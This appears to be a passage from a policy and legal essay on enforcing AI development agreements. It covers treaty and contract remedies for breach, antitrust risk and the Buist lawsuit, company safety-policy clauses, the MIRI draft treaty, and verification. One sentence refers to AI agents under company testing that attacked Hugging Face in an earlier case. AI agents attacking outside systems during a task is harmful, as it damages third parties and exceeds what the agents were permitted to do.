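Small breaches would accumulate, honest errors would happen, and governments would look for pretexts in any agreement, even one about fishing. Other parts of the argument depend on how dangerous the regulated systems are. These include whether slightly exceeding a limit could have irreversible effects, how much protection the parties would lose by ending the agreement, and whether anyone would believe a threat to leave.

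Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the current course of AI development is unacceptably likely to lead to human extinction. They want the world to prepare to halt frontier development until researchers can justify confidence in continuing safely. On this view, even a 0.6 per cent chance of crossing into danger is intolerable. A supporter of a halt would therefore have reason to grade every overrun as severe and demand that the party seal the model at once.

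If a slightly larger run by A might kill everyone, so might one by B, which makes it especially reckless to respond to A's breach by suspending the limit. Consistent supporters of a halt should therefore be very strict about correcting a breach but very reluctant to let the other parties stop complying. A may also doubt that B would leave the agreement and start a race that B considers suicidal.

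Supporters of pacing, such as Amodei, want to slow development rather than stop it. Suppose a pacing agreement doubles the limit on training compute every year. A run four per cent over the limit is then only about three weeks ahead of schedule. The party can correct its breach by waiting three extra weeks before its next increase.

If the violator refuses, the others could move their own schedules forward by three weeks. They would lose some of the time they had gained for safety work, but they would remove the violator's advantage, and the threat would be believable. A supporter of pacing might reasonably accept this limited suspension, while a supporter of a halt would not.

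The two groups may agree more closely as AI systems become more capable. Amodei's November proposal includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a three-week lead could matter far more when systems are close to that capability than it does now. A pacing agreement could therefore allow matching adjustments only until a model shows a specified capability, and after that forbid parties from exceeding the limit in response to another's breach.

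## Agreements between AI companies

Contract law governs an agreement between AI companies, so a party can take a breach to a court or an arbitrator. A court can award damages and, where money would be inadequate, order a company to stop a training run. In this respect, such an agreement is easier to enforce than a treaty.

Courts may refuse to enforce a promise that violates competition (antitrust) law. The US Supreme Court held in *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982) that judges must consider this defence before they enforce a contract. If two companies sue a third for exceeding a shared training limit, the third could answer that the limit was illegal from the start.

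### When a breach permits termination

American courts often use section 241 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), which lists five circumstances for deciding whether a failure to perform is material. Under section 241, unlike Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, materiality depends mostly on the consequences of the particular failure.

Suppose the pact requires ten outside evaluations before a model's release and forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In one case, X releases a model after nine evaluations, reports the omission and completes the last one nine days later. In the other, X secretly trains a model with three times the permitted compute.

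| Circumstance in section 241 | Missed evaluation | Prohibited training run |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the other parties lose | Little, if the late test finds no danger | Most of it, since they gave up such runs themselves |
| Whether damages can compensate them | Largely, since X can pay for further checks | Hardly, since nobody can price the lead or the danger |
| What X would forfeit if the pact ended | Its investment in joint testing | The same investment |
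| How likely X is to cure the failure | It already has | It can delete the model, but its engineers keep what they learned |
| Whether X acted in good faith | Probably | No |

The missed evaluation is probably not material, so Y and Z can claim damages but must keep their own promises. The training run is material, but under the *Restatement* Y and Z cannot end the contract immediately. They may first suspend their own performance, and may end the contract only if X does not cure the failure within a reasonable time. That time is shorter if waiting would prevent them from making other arrangements.

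American contract law therefore has a step between damages and termination that Article 60 lacks. Suspending performance is risky, because if Y stops performing and a court later finds that X's breach was not material, Y is the one in material breach. Y may also owe the same restraint to Z, so the pact should specify which duties a party may suspend and towards whom.

Companies from different countries could instead choose the *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works to harmonise private law. Article 7.3.1 permits termination for a "fundamental" non-performance. Like section 241, it considers how much the wronged party loses and whether termination would cause the other party too great a loss. It also considers whether strict compliance is essential under the contract, whether the breach was intentional or reckless,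 and whether it gives the wronged party reason to doubt the other party's future performance.

These additions could change the result for the missed evaluation. If X skipped the tenth test on purpose to meet a launch date, Y and Z would have a much better case for termination, even if the model proved harmless. They would also have a case after an accidental overrun of four per cent if the contract made strict compliance with the limit essential. Drafters can avoid that result by specifying how large an overrun must be to justify termination.

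### Cure periods and agreed damages

Under Article 7.1.5 of the UNIDROIT *Principles*, Y can give X a reasonable additional period to perform a late duty. If X misses the new deadline, Y may terminate even though the original delay was not fundamental, unless the unperformed duty is only a minor part of what X owes. Y could therefore give X 30 days to complete the missed evaluation and terminate if X did nothing, but it could not terminate over a missing appendix to the evaluators' report.

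Commercial contracts often allow 30 days to cure a breach. That is far too long for a training run in progress, since a thousand H100 chips could reach the limit in about 12 days. The pact should require X to stop the run immediately and allow the cure period only for deleting the model and handing over records.

The companies could also agree in advance on the damages for a breach. Under section 356 of the *Restatement*, the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and will not enforce it. California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, presumes that a clause setting damages in a commercial contract is valid, but its courts still expect the sum to bear some relation to the likely loss.

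If a missed test led to about $3 million in costs for an extra evaluation and the other companies' staff time, a court could probably hold X to that amount. An agreed sum of $500 million for the same breach would be a penalty. A large sum is easier to defend for a prohibited run because the loss is hard to prove, but the companies must present it as an estimate of that loss. In the earlier model, a remedy had to be about 1.8 times the cheater's gain to deter a breach. If the others' loss equals that gain, an American court might well refuse to enforce the extra 80 per cent.

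English courts are more permissive. Since *Cavendish Square v. Makdessi* (2015), they refuse to enforce an agreed sum only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in performance. Preventing a dangerous training run would surely be a legitimate interest. Under the UNIDROIT *Principles*, a court or arbitrator enforces the agreed sum but may reduce it if it is grossly excessive.

A flat $500 million for every breach would be especially vulnerable under the rule against penalties, because courts distrust a single sum that covers both trivial and serious breaches. Companies therefore have a legal reason to adopt a graded scheme.

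### Remedies and antitrust risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output. If the agreement's sole purpose was to restrict production, it would be illegal *per se*, and a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal.

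A safety justification may not help much under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. Companies could still defend an AI pact by arguing that it improves their products, for instance through shared tests, but that argument fits joint evaluations better than a shared limit.

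The legal risk is clearest for a coordinated pause, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes among the ways AI developers could work together. A developer whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and they all pause development of that type of model until they have dealt with the risk. The pause does not require a breach, so even a company that kept every promise stops work. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that such a pause could be the most useful safety measure available, and that a court could readily see it as an output restriction.

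Even a pact without a shared slowdown needs remedies, and these carry risks of their own:

| Remedy | Use against X | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Y asks X to explain and correct the breach | Low, unless the companies also exchange release dates or other plans |
| Publication | An independent body publishes its finding | Low if the finding is accurate, higher if Y and Z jointly urge customers to avoid X |
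| Outside audit | Evaluators examine X's systems | Low if the evaluators keep X's secrets from Y and Z |
| Loss of shared information | X no longer receives test methods or research | Moderate, and higher if X needs the information to compete |
| Expulsion | X loses its membership | High if customers or suppliers deal only with members |

The last two remedies can amount to a group boycott, in which competitors jointly cut off a rival. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had organised against retailers who sold copies of their designs. Their guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, ran its own tribunals, fined its members and cut off offending retailers. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the guild and said the boycott would have been unlawful even if copying had been illegal. Using private inspectors and tribunals may therefore carry the same legal risk even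 when they enforce a sensible rule.

The Supreme Court later left more room for expulsion in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that this was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something its members needed to compete. A pact among the leading AI developers might have both.

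AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes a possible example in Project Glasswing, a consortium organised by Anthropic. Its members get exclusive access to the model Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. According to AI Central, an analysis in ProMarket argued in April that this arrangement could violate the Sherman Act. An expelled member would lose a tool that its competitors kept.

X, Y and Z could reduce the risk by opening the pact to any developer, letting an independent body decide on breaches after a hearing, and giving an expelled company a way to rejoin. As in a treaty, urgent safety warnings should be exempt from any suspension.

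The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some antitrust protection. Felstead explains that courts must judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it could cover joint testing but not the training limit. Felstead proposes that Congress extend it to pauses tied to specific dangers, for a limited time and subject to review.

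### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his pacing proposal, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They seek an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss).

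The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers in the United States. According to CBS News, they argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable and that competitors are not permitted to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They accept that safety may require slower development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes their objection that the companies' plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

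The evidence in the complaint consists of public statements and press reports. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint presents the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision not to wait as proof of intent. Stan reports that the complaint calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

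Parallel statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and the companies' statements set no common speed, limit or date. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers received less than they would have without the alleged pact, which is hard to establish for products that kept improving. A graded scheme would considerably weaken the companies' defense that no agreement existed, because a signed limit with inspectors and agreed damages would leave little doubt that they had made one.

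Damages could be large even if each customer lost little. If a slowdown cost each of ten million subscribers $10, the damages would be $300 million after trebling, and each company could be liable for the whole amount.

So far the dispute has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had denied the request. No court appears to have ruled on whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be lawful.

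### US enforcers and the missing guidance

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law. The department's antitrust division was watching collaboration among AI companies well before the lawsuit, as its acting head said in April (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). After Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors.

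Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, was more open. He said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI. He also offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Both accounts can be true if the companies went to officials other than Woodward.

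Mondaq reports that two former enforcers also rejected an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, said that laws already dealt with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needed no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it.

Antitrust law is more likely to allow AI companies to share safety information than to agree on limits to development. The 2014 US antitrust guidance on cybersecurity covers sharing technical information, such as the signatures of known threats and ways to defend against them. A company could cite it to support warning a competitor about a flaw in a widely used model. The guidance gives little support to an agreement on training compute or release dates, because these directly affect what the companies produce.

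There has been no general guidance on collaboration between competitors since the agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when AI Central reviewed the matter after comments closed in May. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should assess companies' AI compliance programmes (STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026)). This guidance covers oversight within a single company and does not settle what competitors may agree to.

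Antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption and wanted guidance instead. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert cited the *Professional Engineers* case and warned that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against lost competition.

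A favourable letter would help X, Y and Z, but it would not protect them from lawsuits by consumers such as the Buist plaintiffs, because agency guidance can persuade a court but does not bind it. A statutory limit would protect the companies much better, since each would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

A court order against the companies might have the same effect. On 12 November four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models (Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*). They rely on the state's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health. Three of the four Buist defendants, and SpaceXAI, could each slow down on their own without antitrust risk, but the risk arises if they agree to do it together.

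### Broken public pledges

A company can face legal consequences for a public safety promise even if it has no agreement with other companies. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

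If an AI company advertises that outside evaluators test every model before release, and then releases one without a test, its claim is specific and false. The FTC generally presumes that an express claim is material. A slogan such as "we take safety seriously" would be much harder to challenge. A promise about future conduct would also be much harder to challenge, unless the company never intended to keep it or continued to advertise it after abandoning it.

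The case would be less certain if X secretly carried out a training run above a limit it had publicly promised. X would have misled the public, but it could argue that the limit did not influence people who chose its chatbot to draft emails. Business customers who had asked about the limit before signing would be better witnesses.

Deception law therefore addresses the gap between what a company says and what it does. X can usually avoid liability by announcing a weaker policy before acting on it, even if the weaker policy is dangerous. A precise promise also exposes X to more legal risk than a vague one. In November a federal judge allowed deceptive-advertising and contract claims over Anthropic's offer of "5x or 20x more usage" to proceed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. Subscribers can compare their usage with those figures, but a pledge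 to develop AI responsibly would give them no such figure to check.

The FTC's remedies form a rough graded scheme. A first case often ends with no fine, only an order that forbids further deception and requires years of reporting. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it.

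Y and Z may also be able to sue X themselves. The Lanham Act allows a company to sue a competitor whose false advertising has damaged its business. Unlike a boycott, such a lawsuit leaves the decision about X's conduct to a court.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Some developers' safety policies allow them to relax a safeguard in response to a rival's actions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

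The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar condition, which applied if another developer's conduct posed a serious risk to the world. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the general promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

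These clauses work much like a suspension of the company's own duties, but nobody has to find a breach. The rival may never have promised to use the safeguard. The rival has no right to notice or a hearing, and the company that benefits from the relaxation decides whether the condition has been met. OpenAI's clause at least requires public acknowledgement and limits how far the company can relax its safeguards.

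Suppose people could score safeguards from 0 to 100, X and Y both score 90, and an outsider releases a comparable model that scores 40. Under a clause like OpenAI's, X and Y could each drop to 60 if they judged that this added little risk. If the outsider later improved to 90, X and Y should have to tighten their safeguards again, but the clause has no timetable for this, a problem that an expiry date on the permission to lower safeguards would solve.

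A condition based on a lead is easier to meet. If X and Y are level, neither has a significant lead, so both are free of the promise to pause even if each has kept every safeguard. The promise binds a company only when it is well ahead, which is when it faces the least competitive pressure.

The companies have a serious reason for such clauses. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the world may face almost the same danger, with less safety research at the frontier. This argument is strongest when the rival's model is already available and weakest when the company only expects one. An outside evaluator could check whether the rival's model is available before the company relaxes any commitment.

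OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead notes that the charter sets no measurable criteria for this, and that keeping the promise could amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it doesn't prohibit a company from lowering its own safeguards without consulting anyone. Under antitrust law, a company therefore faces less legal risk if it judges its rivals alone than if it joins them in a pact with an impartial procedure.

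### Evidence from industry self-regulation

Chemical companies tried self-regulation after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Their American trade association required members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and openness. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members among about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for plant size and type of production. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

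*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, examined a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and found a worse result for the programme. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

King and Lenox suggest that firms could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, because it had no outside checks and no effective penalties at the time. Neither study can rule out that other differences between members and non-members explain the results, and the codes covered more than emissions. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a shared promise changes conduct when there are no remedies for breaking it.

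American nuclear operators built a stricter system after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO escalated its criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where the regulator had found operators asleep in 1987. INPO's president eventually took the matter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

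Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one a year or fewer by the mid-1990s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there is no comparison group, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same period. INPO could also rely on the commission's power to close a plant, as it had at Peach Bottom.

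Like the nuclear operators, AI companies could all face restrictions after an accident at one of them. But most American utilities of the 1980s had regional monopolies and lost little by helping one another. X, Y and Z compete for the same customers, so they have more reason to exaggerate a rival's faults and would face more antitrust risk if they rated one another. An independent institute with its own inspectors would reduce both problems.

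The evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises is mixed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments that the companies began making in 2023. The researchers counted only what companies disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

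A company may protect its weights well and still score zero because it does not disclose its security measures. The study therefore measures how much outsiders can verify, which is less than what companies do. The lack of verifiable information is still a serious problem for an agreement with remedies, because the other companies cannot respond to a breach that nobody outside the offending company can see.

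## What draft AI treaties provide and what a complete scheme needs

Unlike companies bound by a contract, states can take a breach to court only if they have accepted the court's jurisdiction, so an AI treaty needs its own procedure for establishing what happened and choosing a remedy. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets deadlines measured in hours and days and permits responses up to military force, but it ties neither the deadlines nor the responses to a grade of breach.

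### Complaints under the MIRI draft

Suppose that state B suspects state A of a forbidden training run. Under Article XI of the draft, the dispute would proceed as follows:

1. B notifies A of its concern. It also informs the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the monitoring.
2. A acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within 5 days.
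3. If this does not settle the matter, B may ask the Council to help adjudicate. B may also request a challenge inspection, meaning an inspection of a suspected site at short notice.
4. If the Council determines that A violated the agreement, it may require extra monitoring or restrictions, make A give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that the parties take "protective actions", which can include force.

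The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days for a clarification. Scher and his co-authors chose 5 days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long. But Article XI of their draft sets no deadline for the Council's own decision, so A could answer on time and continue its run while the Council deliberates.

The Council may choose any of the four responses for any violation. It could confiscate a state's chips over a late report, or answer a secret training run with a few more inspections. It has the same choice if a state punishes a whistleblower or reveals their identity. Article IX requires each state to penalise researchers and organisations that do forbidden research in proportion to the severity of the violation, but Article XI has no such rule for the states themselves.

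This freedom is defensible because drafters can't foresee every breach, and a rigid list might force the Council into a bad response. But it helps little if the Council's members can't agree.

### The accused member's veto

The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and its "proactive" decisions require consensus. The draft does not define "proactive", but the term probably covers a finding of violation. A separate rule requires consensus for every challenge inspection, so if the United States suspects a hidden data centre in China, China can block the inspection, and the United States could do the same. Either could also use its veto to protect an ally.

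Once the Council has approved an inspection, the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another party may meanwhile search people and vehicles that leave it. Each country may face up to 20 such inspections a year. However, the inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, which gives the inspected state another chance to delay unless the parties have agreed on names beforehand.

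The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and his co-authors modelled these inspections, has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. But states may be unwilling to risk a diplomatic quarrel even when they have a strong right to inspect. None requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

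The veto matters less at declared sites, where the draft provides for continuous monitoring. American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and the technical body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. A hidden site has no resident inspectors. The two governments could watch it with satellites and spies, but they would need an inspection to resolve any disagreement about what they saw.

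### Force without a vote

Article XII of the draft lets any single party take protective actions if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is carrying out or about to carry out activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions may include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware.

These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the acting state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

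If A sits on the Executive Council, B therefore needs A's consent to inspect a suspected data centre but not to bomb it. The Council reviews each protective action afterwards, but B could probably block a finding against itself if it is also a member. The version of *Article XII* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also requires the Council to report its review to a conference of all the parties. Reporting would expose a dubious decision to the other parties but would not let them overturn it.

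In a post defending the agreement, MIRI describes the protective actions as a "graduated ladder" that rises from sanctions through cyber interdiction to the seizure or disabling of hardware. A state moves to a harsher action as milder pressure fails or time runs out. The gravity of the breach affects the choice of action only through the general requirement of proportionality.

Article II makes the ladder more dangerous for a party that has made a small mistake, because under it the parties assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. In case B, a hardware fault took an approved run four per cent over the limit. On a literal reading, nobody had authorised the excess, so the parties would assume it had the hostile purpose that Article XII requires. A strike over that run would be plainly disproportionate, but the assumption would give a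 state most of the pretext it needed for one.

The presumption is sensible for a hidden cluster, because the owner should not escape consequences by claiming that it was only building a better chatbot. Drafters could limit the presumption to undeclared runs, or let the accused party use its records to rebut it.

Even a well-drafted Article XII could not settle whether such force is lawful, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. The Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this allows force against an imminent attack, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

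### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those 12 months, it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it remains exposed to protective actions.

Withdrawal would therefore be worse for a party than most of the remedies for breach, which is the reverse of Canada's position under the Kyoto Protocol. However, it would be difficult to make a superpower dismantle its data centres when it withdraws. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. For example, the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences.

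The draft treaty's articles on disputes, protective action and withdrawal contain no rule on suspending or terminating the agreement for breach, so the general law of treaties, including Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, would apply. A party could claim that another had committed a material breach and, after three months' notice, try to suspend its own training limit without disabling its chips as the exit conditions require. If drafters want those conditions to hold, they need to state that the treaty's own remedies replace Article 60.

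Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because of the danger from outsiders. An outsider might acquire enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and start to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the members should be free to respond by then. A longer notice period would give the remaining parties more protection from the one that leaves, but it would delay every member's response to an outsider. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

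Finke leaves open what to do about a withdrawal that the other parties consider illegitimate. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many states still don't recognise that withdrawal.

Finke's agreement would also end after five years unless the parties extended it for two more. A known end date weakens every remedy that works by withholding future benefits. A two-year loss of chip imports is a serious threat in the first year, but with six months left, three quarters of the loss would fall after the agreement expired. The parties could carry unfinished remedies into an extension, but the threat would then depend on whether they expected to extend.

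### Ambiguous evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. An appendix deals with evidence that neither proves nor rules out a breach. It lists five responses, from mildest to most severe:

1. The inspecting state asks for clarification.
2. It investigates the particular site, activity or employees more closely, for instance with more frequent random checks.
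3. It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. A compliance test that usually gives only a yes or no might reveal more detail, and in the end foreign inspectors might read the developer's code.
4. It demands that the accused switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. The parties apply part of a penalty, or apply the full penalty with some probability.

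The list usefully supplements a graded scheme because its responses escalate with suspicion and urgency rather than with the gravity of a proven breach. The first four responses either produce better evidence or contain the danger while evidence is gathered.

The partial penalty is harder to justify. Baker and his co-authors want to deter a party from building up a large violation through many ambiguous steps. Suppose A diverts a small amount of computing time on ten occasions, and inspectors think each has a 30 per cent chance of being a breach. If they require near certainty, they never penalise A. If they impose 30 per cent of the penalty each time, A receives the equivalent of three full penalties, but so would an honest party with ten equally suspicious readings. The results on weak evidence in repeated games favour examining the ten readings together and reserving the penalty for strong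 evidence.

The appendix does not settle who decides to move from one response to the next, how strong the evidence must be, how long a pause may last, or who bears the cost if the suspicion was mistaken.

### A conditional treaty and automatic prevention

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional treaty. National AI safety institutes would audit every model above a compute threshold, and states would have to ensure that development paused if the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable. The recommendation includes no grades of breach, no remedy against a state that lets the developer continue, and no rule for leaving the treaty.

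Evidence is also a problem because, as the review acknowledges, an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country. The institutes would therefore have to accept one another's results. In a dispute over an American model, the main evidence would come from an agency of the American government.

The review describes a possible remedy proposed by Robert Trager and others. An international organisation would certify states that enforce its safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A state that lost its certificate would face these restrictions without a separate vote on sanctions. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. But a state either has the certificate or doesn't, so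 a graded scheme would need several levels of certification.

Other proposals would make some breaches harder or impossible. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse to launch a training run above the treaty's limit. The article also argues that the law should attribute the agents' actions to the state that deploys them, so that a government could not blame a breach on its software.

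The article covers only agents deployed by states, so it leaves out agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in case C, which a company was testing. A government that meant to cheat could use human engineers instead, or agents without the restriction.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss hardware that could automatically shut down a large cluster once it exceeds a limit. They compare this to payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers receive their wages. Fining a data centre or seizing its chips afterwards is more like collecting unpaid tax. A reliable cap would have stopped the run in case B at 10^24 FLOP, leaving no breach to grade. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not all ready for use. The parties would also still need a remedy for someone who disabled the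 cap.

### How far a run gets while the parties deliberate

The MIRI draft rates an H100 chip at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A real training run uses only part of this capacity, so 4 × 10^14 is a reasonable estimate of the useful speed. The figure of 10^15 in the earlier examples is for faster, less precise arithmetic. At the useful speed, 5,000 chips perform 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP during the sixth day and complete the forbidden 3 × 10^24 FLOP run in case E in about 17 days.

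| Time allowed | Where the period comes from | Compute that 5,000 chips perform in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Access to a challenged site in the MIRI draft | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5 days | Clarification in the MIRI draft | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10 days | Clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 30 days | A common cure period in commercial contracts | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
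| 90 days | Syria's cure period in 2020 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

Suppose that B discovers the hidden cluster ten days into the run and complains at once. Suppose also that A takes its five days to reply, the Council approves an inspection the same day, and A opens the site 24 hours later. Inspectors would then arrive on day 16, when the run is 92 per cent complete. If they could enter 24 hours after the complaint, they would arrive on day 11, when the run is 63 per cent complete.

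Five days can therefore determine whether A finishes the model, but even under the faster procedure A is well over the limit. If each chip ran at the higher speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, A would have finished within a week, before B noticed anything. No panel can hear both sides and reach a fair verdict in a day, so the parties need a way to stop a suspicious run before they know whether it is a breach.

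### Establishing the facts

A complete scheme needs a body to establish the facts, and each option has a weakness. A council of governments has authority, but its members will protect their allies. A permanent inspectorate has expertise and can act quickly, but it depends on governments for its budget and access. Independent experts chosen for each case are harder to influence, but they need time to learn the details, and most people who understand frontier training have ties to the companies or governments involved.

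National intelligence services may be the first to spot a hidden cluster. But they often can't show their evidence without revealing its source, and they make mistakes, as American and British services did about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The parties could let intelligence trigger an inspection but require inspectors to confirm the facts before anyone imposes a penalty.

The fact-finder also needs a standard of proof. Let p be the probability that A is in breach, H the harm of failing to act if A is guilty, and W the harm of acting if A is innocent. Acting causes less expected harm when

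pH > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (W + H).

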